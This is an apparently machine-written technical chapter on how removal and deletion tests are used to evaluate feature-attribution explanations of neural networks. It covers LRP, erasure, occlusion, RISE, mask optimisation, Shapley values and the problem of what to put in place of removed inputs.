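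Deletion is at least the same operation for all three networks, and Arras and colleagues do interpret the differences between them. Accuracy fell faster in the networks with two-word and three-word filters, probably because deleting a word also disturbs patterns that include its neighbours. They call this weak evidence that these filters respond to word combinations as well as to single words.

### The same test on film reviews

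For the recurrent network, Arras and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, each labelled on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The network was an existing bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM carries a memory from word to word and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to set how much of it passes. A bidirectional LSTM combines one LSTM that processes the sentence forwards with another that processes it backwards.

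LRP had no rule for multiplying a signal by a gate. Arras and colleagues gave all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate's value has already determined how large the product is, and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the layers above.

The test set has 2,210 sentences, but the deletion experiments used only the 1,849 with at least ten words and removed up to five words from each. As with the newsgroup posts, LRP had the strongest effect on both correctly classified and misclassified sentences, and sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the misclassified ones.

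The misclassified group was large because the network chose the correct label, out of five, for only 46.3% of full sentences. The group also included near misses, such as "negative" for "very negative", so a rise in accuracy can reflect a small shift on the sentiment scale.

Deleting a word from a sentence can also change what the remaining words mean, so the effect of a deletion is not always the loss of that word's own contribution. This difficulty is not visible in a list of topic words. The network misclassified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us", and LRP marked "fails" as strong evidence against the correct class. But if "fails" is removed, a human reader will take "never" to negate "engage" and read the praise as a complaint. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) gave the network the shorter sentence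 "never engages us", and it predicted "negative".

It seems to matter less whether a test sets the word vectors to zero or removes the words and shortens the sentence. Arras and colleagues tried both methods on the same network and data and got similar results.

### Erasure as the explanation

Li and colleagues skip the separate explanation method. They erase one part of the representation, run the network again, and take the damage as that part's importance. Let *ℓ(e)* be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example *e*, and let *ℓ(e, ¬d)* be the same quantity after erasing part *d*. The importance of *d* is the average relative increase over a set of examples *E*:

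$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{\ell(e, \neg d) - \ell(e)}{\ell(e)}$$

Li and colleagues print the subtraction in the opposite order, but only this order fits their tables, where the most important words have large positive scores and no score is below −1. The printed formula gives scores with reversed signs.

Dividing by *ℓ(e)* can let confident predictions dominate the average. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.1, the word's importance is 2.3. If the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, the importance is 9.5, because the loss before erasure was tiny.

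Li and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford sentences. The word "masterpiece" had an importance of 3.3 in the plain network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, and other sentiment words showed a similar pattern. They conclude that LSTMs focus better on such words, presumably because of their gates. That may be right, but a more confident network would also get higher scores from their importance formula.

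Part *d* can be a word, a dimension of the word vectors or a hidden unit. When Li and colleagues erased hidden units one at a time, the units in higher layers had lower and more even scores than the input dimensions. They infer that the network draws on a few important input dimensions and spreads the information over many units, so erasing any one unit does less harm.

### The dimension that took over

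The most instructive result concerns GloVe, another set of ready-made word vectors. Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks, such as identifying a word's part of speech, recognising names and predicting how common a word is. They erased a dimension of the 50-dimensional vectors by setting it to zero, and found that dimension 31 dominated almost every task.

They then removed dimension 31 from the vectors and trained new networks. Dimension 26, which had not stood out before, now dominated. Importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions only after they removed both dimensions and retrained. Word frequency explains about 55% of the variation in dimension 31 and 27% in dimension 26.

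| Dimensions removed before training | Part-of-speech accuracy | Name recognition accuracy | Sentiment accuracy | Error in predicting frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.857 | 0.349 |
| 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.355 |
| 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.860 | 0.413 |

Li and colleagues' claim that performance does not drop after removing dimensions 26 and 31 and retraining holds for most of the tasks, but the error in predicting word frequency rose by 18%, as one would expect if these dimensions carry frequency. Sentiment accuracy dipped when only dimension 31 was removed, but the dip amounts to about 17 of 446 test words and vanished when dimension 26 was removed too, so it may well be chance.

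The first network depended on dimension 31, since zeroing it hurt performance the most. But a newly trained network could do nearly all of the tasks just as well without it. Importance measured by erasure therefore describes one trained network, not how much the task requires the information.

### Words that mislead the network

A negative importance means the network does better without the word. The lower limit is −1, where erasing the word would remove the loss completely. In the bidirectional LSTM, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", so erasing it cut the loss to a tenth of its original value.

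Li and colleagues use such words to diagnose errors, and the list shows clear patterns. Some strongly emotional words, such as "shame" in a favourable review, only describe the plot. Others change their sentiment in context, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network also made errors on statements about things that had not happened ("i should be enjoying this") and on praise inside a concession, as with "revelatory".

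Arras and colleagues deleted this kind of word from misclassified texts, using LRP to predict each word's effect from the intact text. Li and colleagues instead find such words by trying each deletion, which requires the correct label and an extra run of the network for every word.

### The fewest words that change the decision

Erasing words one at a time cannot show the effect of removing several together. Li and colleagues therefore also look for the smallest set of words *D* whose removal changes the label *L* that the network gives to a text *e*:

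$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

Trying every combination of words is infeasible for their data, hotel reviews with an average length of 120 words. Instead, they train a second model by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to go through a review and decide for each word whether to delete it, while the classifier stays fixed. If the label changes, the reward is 1 divided by the number of deleted words; otherwise it is zero. A penalty for switching between keeping and deleting encourages the model to remove whole phrases, so the result is not strictly the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the label.

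The classifiers predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for a hotel's rooms, service, location or value. For a network with attention, the search mostly picked out phrases about the aspect being rated. For a bidirectional LSTM, it had to delete more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the attention network is the better and more interpretable model.

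The evidence is thin, since the paper reports results for only four reviews and gives no random baseline. The LSTM was also a poor classifier, with 29.8% accuracy on room ratings, compared with 41.1% for a simple model based on word pairs. Any new label counts as a change, even a move from five points to four.

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) raise a deeper objection to explaining decisions by minimal sets. They trained a network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest part of a sequence that preserves the answer "yes" is a single 8, but the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s. They call this hindsight bias, because a search can show afterwards that an input was dispensable even though the network used it and could not have ruled it out in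 advance. Searching for deletions that change the decision has the same problem. If there is one more 8 than there are 1s, deleting any single 8 changes the correct answer, so the search would give one digit as the explanation for a decision that depends on counting all the 8s and 1s.

Erasure scores also have a built-in advantage in a deletion test, because they measure almost exactly what the test measures. Arras and colleagues allowed for this when they deleted up to three words from the film-review sentences. They set the effect of deleting words at random to 0 and the effect of deleting the words chosen by probability-based erasure scores to 100. On this scale, LRP, which computes its scores without deleting any words, reached 97 for correctly classified sentences.

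Arras and colleagues also tested both methods on a task with a known answer, in which a tiny LSTM had to subtract one number from another in a sequence of otherwise irrelevant numbers. LRP assigned 99% of the relevance to the two numbers that mattered, while erasure assigned them only 25%. Both methods had been almost perfect when the task was addition. They suspect that the network produced meaningless outputs when one of the two numbers was missing, because it had always received both in training.

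## Using removal to compute the explanation itself

Image researchers have also computed explanations by removal, as Li and colleagues did with words. The earliest image method covered here slides a grey patch over a photograph. Later ones hide many random parts at once or search for the mask with the largest effect. A high score means something different in each method, which affects how well the explanation does in a removal test.

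### A sliding grey patch

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus asked whether a network recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other places. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual procedure, in which the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. This method, known as occlusion, produces a map of the probability for each position of the square, where low values mark the areas that matter.

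In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the top label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. The image region that most activates one part of a network is therefore a poor guide to which region determines the output.

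Occlusion runs the network once for each position of the occluding patch and once on the intact image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a square patch 64 pixels wide, moved in steps of 8 pixels, on images 224 pixels wide. If the patch stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, which requires 441 runs on occluded images.

The score for each square, often called a leave-one-out score, is the drop in output when only that square is removed, which is Δ(*S*) for a single region. The size of the square matters a good deal, because a small square may leave enough of a large object for the network to recognise it. A single square also cannot hide two dogs at opposite ends of a picture.

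### Averaging over random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, hides about half of the image at a time:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and mark each cell "keep" or "hide" with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it to that size at a random offset. The mask now has soft edges, where it dims pixels instead of blacking them out.
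3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the network and record the probability of the class.
4. After *N* masks, average the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced.

For pixel *u*, with *M_i(u)* for the value of mask *i* there, the score is

$$r_u = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_c(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

The grid is coarse because hiding pixels independently can make the output erratic and would require many more samples. Even a grid of 49 cells can be filled in about 560 trillion ways. Petsiuk and colleagues sample 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They concede that this takes a lot of computation and that the maps are still sometimes noisy. The error of a sampled average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the noise takes four times as many masks.

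In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also predicted a cow, and RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE needs only the network's outputs, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks, as a control for methods that depend on a network's gradients or internal layers.

A pixel's RISE score is the average output when the pixel is visible, not the drop in output when it is hidden. A pixel that has no effect gets the average output over all masks, which may be well above zero, so only the differences between scores within a map are meaningful. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that RISE is close to the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that takes the average output when part of the input is visible and subtracts the average when that part is hidden. If every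 part is kept independently half of the time, the exact RISE score equals the overall average plus half the Banzhaf value, so both rank the parts identically.

### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replace sampling with a search. Their mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, usually by heavy blurring. Write Φ(*x*; *m*) for the masked image. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to lower the class probability while deleting as little as possible:

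$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{1}-m\rVert_1 + P_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

The first term is the amount deleted, and λ sets its weight. The preservation game is the reverse, a search for the smallest part of the image that keeps the probability high.

The search takes 300 steps of gradient descent, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. It therefore needs access to the network's gradients, despite the "black boxes" in the paper's title.

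Without constraints, the search can find masks that lower the output by adding patterns that disrupt the classification instead of removing what the network had used. One mask added swirls around the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes in the sky but left the pole the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi therefore enlarge the mask from a coarse grid, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift it by a few pixels at random during the search.

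They also checked whether the masks worked only with blur. On 5,000 images, simplified versions of the masks lowered the output quickly with a constant colour or noise as well as with blur, which is decent evidence that they mark regions the network needs. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training images for that class do seem to contain more spoons than jars.

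A low mask value means that a pixel belongs to a small set whose joint removal suppresses the output. The value does not measure how much that pixel contributes, and the set changes with λ.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the earlier formula trades off output, area and smoothness, which have no common unit. They fix the area instead. Among smooth masks that keep a fraction *a* of the image, they look for the one with the highest logit:

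$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \,\in\, \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m\rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

Here |Ω| is the number of pixels and 𝓜 the set of smooth masks. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. They then report the smallest area that reaches a chosen output, by default the output for the intact image.

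Fong and colleagues use six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. Each area takes 1,600 steps, so all six take 9,600 forward and 9,600 backward passes. They infer that no smaller region could produce the same output. Strictly, this holds only if the search has found the best mask for every smaller area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee.

For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the classifier's output never fell as the unblurred area grew towards the size that restored the full image's output. In a photograph of a porcupine, though, keeping only about 15% of the image unblurred gave a higher score than the whole image did. Either the rest of the image contains evidence against "porcupine" or the blur itself raises the score.

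Dabkowski and Gal produced masks faster by training a second network to generate them in a single pass. This shifts most of the computation to training.

### Three choices behind the methods

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods, including LIME and several based on Shapley values, by three choices: how the method removes inputs, which output it measures, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, so any removal technique can go with any summary.

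| Method | Replacement | Output | Summary | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Grey square | Class probability | Drop when one region is missing | One per position, e.g. 441 |
| RISE | Black, with soft edges | Class probability | Average output when a pixel is visible | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | Blur | Class probability | Small set whose removal suppresses the output | 300, with gradients |
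| Fong and colleagues | Blur | Logit | Set of fixed area that best preserves the output | 1,600 per area, with gradients |

All of these methods summarize the function *v(S)* from the definition of the Shapley value. It has 2^*d* values for *d* inputs, which is far too many to show anyone. Leave-one-out scores use only *d* + 1 of these values, while Shapley values use all of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so most methods estimate them by sampling.

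Covert and colleagues also prove that several summaries are versions of one calculation. LIME's linear fit, without its penalty on large coefficients, gives leave-one-out scores, Banzhaf values or Shapley values, depending only on how much weight each masked copy gets.

The framework helps show what a modification changes. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, worry that networks give overconfident outputs on masked images that look nothing like the training data. In their versions of occlusion, RISE and LIME, they multiply each output by an estimate of how normal the masked image is, from 0 for a fully hidden image to 1 for the intact one. The removal and summary steps stay the same, but the output now combines the network's score for a class with the estimate of how normal the image is. A pixel could therefore gain relevance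 just because showing it makes the image look more normal.

### Two cases with perfect removal

Much of the debate about removal tests concerns what should replace a missing input. Even if that problem were solved, and *v(S)* were exactly what the network would output if its only information were the words in *S*, the removal assumption could still fail, as two invented film reviews show.

The first review contains the words "great", "superb" and "film". The network's output for "positive" is 1 if the input contains "great" or "superb" and 0 if it contains neither, so the two words are redundant evidence.

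The second contains "not", "good" and "film". The output for "negative" is 1 if the input includes both "not" and "good", and 0 otherwise, so the two words are evidence only when they appear together.

In the first review, deleting any one word doesn't change the output, so all three leave-one-out scores are 0. In the second, deleting either "not" or "good" changes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1.

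Shapley values average each word's effect on the output over every possible order of adding the words. In the first review, the output rises from 0 to 1 as soon as either "great" or "superb" is added. In the second, it rises once both "not" and "good" are present. In both reviews, each word of the pair gets the credit for the rise in half of the orders.

| Score | "great", "superb" | "film" (first review) | "not", "good" | "film" (second review) |
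|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 each | 0 |
| Average when visible (RISE) | 1 each | 0.75 | 0.5 each | 0.25 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the first review and 2 in the second, although the output changes by 1 in both. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same criticism of leave-one-out, noting that if two parts of a network play an identical role and either one is enough, both get zero.

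The scores in the RISE row also need careful interpretation. "Film" has no effect in either review, yet it scores higher in the first than "not" and "good" do in the second.

### Following the deletion curves

The test then deletes the words in order of their scores and records the output. Since the two words of each pair are interchangeable, only the position of "film" in this order matters. AOPC is the average fall over the four points of the curve, as before.

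| Position of "film" in the order | Outputs, first review | AOPC | Outputs, second review | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| First | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |

The Shapley ranking puts "film" last in both reviews and produces the best possible curve each time. Leave-one-out does equally well on the second review. On the first, its scores are all tied, so the curve depends on how the software breaks ties. With random tie-breaking, the AOPC averages 0.33.

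The best ranking for the first review gets the same AOPC as the worst for the second. Its curve is flat at the first step, even though no other order does better. A tester who sees a flat start should therefore keep deleting and compare the curve with random orders on the same input before blaming the explanation. Random orders average 0.33 on the first review and 0.67 on the second, so the correct ranking beats the random average by more on the first review, where the curve starts flat.

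The test does not detect a mistake on the second review. Moving "film" ahead of "good" leaves the AOPC at 0.75, because deleting "not" has already reduced the output to 0.

So far the removal assumption has only produced ties, but it fails when one more word affects the output. For example, "fun" could replace "film" in the first review, with an output of 0.8 if "great" or "superb" is present, plus 0.2 if "fun" is present. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "great", 0.4 for "superb" and 0.2 for "fun", but deleting "great" alone changes nothing, while deleting "fun" lowers the output by 0.2. If the test stops after one word, the leave-one-out ranking scores better because it starts with "fun". After two words, the Shapley ranking has lowered the output by 0.8 and the leave-one-out ranking by only 0.2. Which ranking scores better therefore depends on where the tester stops, even though nothing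 is wrong with the removal.

One might reply that "great" doesn't matter as long as "superb" is there. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes how much an input contributes to a prediction from whether it is redundant once all the others are known. Shapley values measure contribution and can be positive even for a redundant input, while leave-one-out tests for redundancy. In the removal assumption, "the inputs that matter most" could mean either, so a tester has to decide which one the explanation was supposed to identify.

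Shapley values are not a reliable ground truth either. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs a small classifier that predicts class 1 exactly when the first of three features equals 1. For one such input, the other two features get larger absolute Shapley values than the first, even though they can affect the output only when the first feature has some other value. This happens because the Shapley calculation averages over those cases too. Deleting those two features first would also give a flat curve, this time because the ranking is wrong.

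### What a single ranking leaves out

The two reviews have identical Shapley values, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, though one network needs either word and the other needs both. No reader could recover that difference from the scores. To find it, a tester has to remove the words together as well as separately:

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(\{a,b\}) - \Delta(\{a\}) - \Delta(\{b\})$$

For "great" and "superb" this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For "not" and "good" it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Inputs that contribute separately give zero. A short text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, which is a manageable number to test. Testing pairs is not always enough, though. If the review also contained "brilliant", and any one of "great", "superb" and "brilliant" was enough to keep the prediction, deleting any two would still change nothing.

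*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) measures how much error any list of scores must have. The deletion error for a set of inputs is the gap between the drop in output when the set is removed and the sum of the set's scores. Removing "not", "good" or both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores would each have to be 1 to match the single removals but add up to 1 to match the joint removal. The errors over these three sets therefore total at least 1 for any choice of scores. The paper conjectures that this minimum total grows exponentially with the number of inputs that must occur together, although the number of sets also grows exponentially.

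### Removing sets and removing single inputs

A leave-one-out score predicts only the first step of a deletion curve. By the second step, the text has already lost a word, and deleting another may have quite a different effect than deleting it from the full text. An explanation built from single removals can therefore do badly in a cumulative test even if every score is exactly right.

Covert and colleagues found this effect in a real network when they compared pixel rankings on 100 handwritten digits. The rankings differed only in the summary, and they always set removed pixels to zero. They tracked the network's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse, so a larger area under the deletion curve indicates a better ranking. The area was 10.3 for Shapley values and 4.8 for leave-one-out scores. They attribute the success of Shapley values to the test, which, like the Shapley calculation,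 removes sets of pixels of every size.

Covert and colleagues then computed the scores with a second network, trained to reproduce the first one's outputs from incomplete images. Removing a single pixel now barely changed the output, and the leave-one-out maps were mostly noise. They suspect this happened because pixels are strongly correlated, so the neighbours of a missing pixel can reveal what it was.

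Optimised masks avoid this problem by removing sets from the start, but the result depends on whether the search looks for inputs to delete or inputs to keep. For the review with "great" and "superb", the deletion game has to remove both words to change the output, while the preservation game can keep either one alone. For "not" and "good", deleting one word is enough, but preserving the output takes both. A preservation mask that keeps only "great" is therefore a correct solution to the preservation game, even though deleting "great" alone does not change the output.

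## Choosing what replaces a removed input

A real network needs some value in place of a removed word or pixel, so a tester always measures the output on an altered input. The invented film reviews in the last section left out this replacement step. If the altered input resembles nothing in the training data, the output may change because the input is strange rather than because evidence is missing. This is the off-distribution objection to removal tests, and it applies equally to explanations computed by removal.

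In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a sentiment classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, a filler normally used to bring short texts up to a standard length, the probability fell to 0.890, even though a comma is hardly evidence that a film is good.

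The measured drop therefore has two parts:

$$\Delta(S) = E(S) + A(S)$$

*E(S)* is the drop due to the missing evidence, and *A(S)* is the effect of whatever replaces it. The tester can measure only their sum. *A(S)* usually differs between sets of *k* inputs, so it doesn't cancel out when the tester compares two rankings. For example, a hundred scattered black pixels disturb an image network differently from one black square of the same area.

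### Confident answers to meaningless text

A network's output can stay high even when its input is strange. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the *least* important word from a text as long as the network's prediction stayed the same. The tasks were answering questions about a paragraph, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about pictures.

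The network still correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A search for the shortest remaining text left an average of 2.3 words in the questions about paragraphs and pictures, and 1.5 in the sentence task.

When people worked from the remnants, their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. Feng and colleagues also showed people a remnant next to an equally short random selection of words from the same text, and people preferred each about half the time.

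Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach a network to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the networks further to be uncertain about the remnants, the average remnant of a question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

Another possible reading is that the network may have been answering largely from the paragraph, since the experiment shortened only the question. In that case the question words mattered little to the network, and an explanation that gave them low scores would be faithful. The human results show what readers can learn from the remaining words, not what the network used. Still, a tester who removes the least relevant words first cannot take a high output as proof that the remaining words contain the evidence.

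The experiment also shows that removing one word can change how the remaining words rank. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word, but removing a single unimportant word made it the least important. Most removal tests rank the words only once, on the intact text, so they don't account for such changes.

### Crosswords and mazes

With images, the more common failure is that the prediction collapses. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions piled up in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", an effect the researchers call missingness bias. A photograph with a grid of black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the squares themselves added evidence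 for that class.

The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was hidden, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original class.

The choice of replacement can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked the squares of an image in four ways, using LIME scores for the network under test, for a second copy trained from a different random start, and for a different architecture, as well as random numbers. On ResNet-50, removing the top-ranked squares changed the prediction about equally fast for all four, so the results did not distinguish an explanation of the network from a random ranking.

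They then turned to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can leave out the tokens of removed patches without replacing them. With patches removed this way, the transformer kept its original prediction for much longer. The test now ranked the transformer's own explanation first and the one from the second copy next. Removing patches according to the other two explanations changed few predictions.

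A missing token could also be unfamiliar to the transformer, which had always received complete images. Jain and colleagues tested this by training another transformer with half of the patches missing, and it behaved much like the ordinary one. They also found that blacking out pixels did less harm to the transformer than to ResNet-50, so part of the improvement comes from the architecture.

Dropping tokens has practical limits. A token can only be kept or dropped whole, which rules out the partly transparent masks of Fong and Vedaldi. If a region cuts across patches, the tester has to drop every token it touches and so removes more than the explanation highlighted. Using black patches instead can still mislead a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumor".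 After they blacked out irrelevant areas, it predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

### What each replacement assumes

| Replacement | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black pixels, a zero vector) | The network treats zero as "nothing here" | Black is also a colour, and blacking out a dark region changes little |
| Mean colour | The average carries no evidence | Flat patches have edges, and regions near the average barely change |
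| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours remain |
| Noise | Random values favour no class | Noise has a texture that natural images lack |
| Patch from another image | Natural content is harmless | The patch may be evidence for a different class |
| Inpainting | The filled-in content is neutral | The software may paint the removed object back |
| Mask token | The network has learned that it means "missing" | Many classifiers never saw the token in training |
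| Cutting the word out | The shorter text is still normal text | The remaining words may change their meaning |
| Average over likely substitutes | The substitutes have realistic probabilities | Parts that are easy to guess get scores near zero |

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with the mean colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for each pixel. The results closely matched those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but they could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs, so it had not removed the information. They also computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The top-ranked squares for any two colours overlapped hardly more than those of two random explanations.

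For text, Kim and colleagues rule out replacing removed words with the mask token of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The token appears in BERT's original training but not when someone later trains a classifier on ordinary sentences. This objection does not apply to a classifier trained with the token.

Inpainting fills a gap to match its surroundings. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple version to avoid visible artefacts in a pixel-flipping test, which compares occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP on two networks. With integrated gradients, the output fell fastest at first and then stalled. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples, which remove little evidence, and reports that the other two methods did not have this problem. So even with inpainting, the early part of a curve may not measure lost evidence.

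### Averaging over likely substitutes

Any single replacement is arbitrary, which suggests trying many and averaging the outputs. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, do this for images. If *z* stands for possible content of the removed part, the output without that part is

$$P_c(x_{\setminus S}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\setminus S})\; P_c(x_{\setminus S}, z)$$

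where *p* is the probability of each content given the rest of the image. A crude version ignores the rest and copies patches from the same position in other photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues instead estimate what belongs in a square of 10 by 10 pixels from the pixels immediately around it.

Their maps concentrated more on the object than those of the crude version, which gave too much weight to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. This suggests that the maps look more sensible, but it is little evidence that they are faithful. The method is also slow. With ten samples per square, one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

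Kim and colleagues apply the same formula to words and take the probabilities from BERT. To save time, they skip substitutes with a probability of 0.00001 or less. They tested the scores on 700 film-review sentences by replacing up to 20% of the words with words from BERT, starting with the highest-scoring. They stopped at 20% because BERT's predictions get worse as more words are missing. The area under the output curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for scores computed with an "unknown word" token and 0.528 for scores computed with padding.

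### When the test shares the explanation's replacement

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, noticed that BERT supplied the replacement words in both the explanation and the test. They reproduced the result and added the simplest alternative method, which scores each word by deleting it. They then ran the test in two ways on both film reviews and sentence pairs.

| Data | How the test removes words | Area for BERT-based scores | Area for cut-out scores |
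|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Cuts them out | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | **0.492** | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Cuts them out | 0.391 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | **0.282** | 0.333 |

Each explanation did best on the test that used the same replacement as the explanation itself, so the original comparison gives little reason to prefer BERT's substitutes. The same bias could affect any removal test of an explanation that is itself computed by removing inputs.

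Pham and colleagues then ran four checks without this bias, two of which retrained the classifier, and found no evidence that the BERT-based scores were better than plain deletion. One check measured agreement with words that people had highlighted, which is a test of plausibility, but the other three found no such evidence either.

They trace the failure to predictable words. When "hot" is removed from "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997 as the missing word. The classifier's average output over BERT's substitutes is therefore at most 0.0003 below its output for the original sentence, and "hot" gets a score near zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when they gave the classifier's last layer random weights. Such words are common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65%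 of cases, depending on the dataset.

Deleting one word also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, which left little for the substitutes to restore. LIME removes about half of the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with words from BERT, its explanations scored slightly but consistently better in the tests with retraining. Natural substitutes thus seem to help most when much of the input is missing, as in the later steps of a deletion curve.

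### Restored evidence and false evidence

Although crude replacements can add false evidence, like the black squares that look like a crossword, natural-looking ones can restore the evidence that the tester meant to remove. If a tester hides a car's wheel, good inpainting software will use the rest of the car to fill the gap with a new wheel. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so an explanation that correctly ranked the wheel first gets a poor score.

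Whether this is an error depends on what the test is meant to measure. Averaging over likely content measures how much a part adds to what the rest of the input already reveals. Zintgraf and colleagues state that a pixel gets a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. Like a leave-one-out score, this average is low for redundant evidence, even if the network uses it.

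Qiu and colleagues add that generated content can look right to people but still fall outside the network's training distribution. They also doubt explanations that depend on whatever a second model generated.

### Forty ways to hide part of an image

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much these choices affect a test's result. They combined five replacements with four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50, for a total of 40 set-ups. The replacements were the mean colour, a colour taken from the same image, a patch from a random training image, simple inpainting, and inpainting by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They divided each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions.

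The study ranked five explanation methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs in each of 40 set-ups. Across these set-ups, removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) produced 23. A researcher who wanted a particular method to rank first could therefore have searched for a set-up in which it did.

To compare the set-ups, Blücher and colleagues measure how far each takes the network outside its scope, the range of inputs on which its output is reliable. They hide random regions, record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, and average this over all amounts hidden to get a score, *R*. A high *R* means that the network can still use what remains of the image. *R* is also the area under the curve for a random ranking, so most testers compute it anyway.

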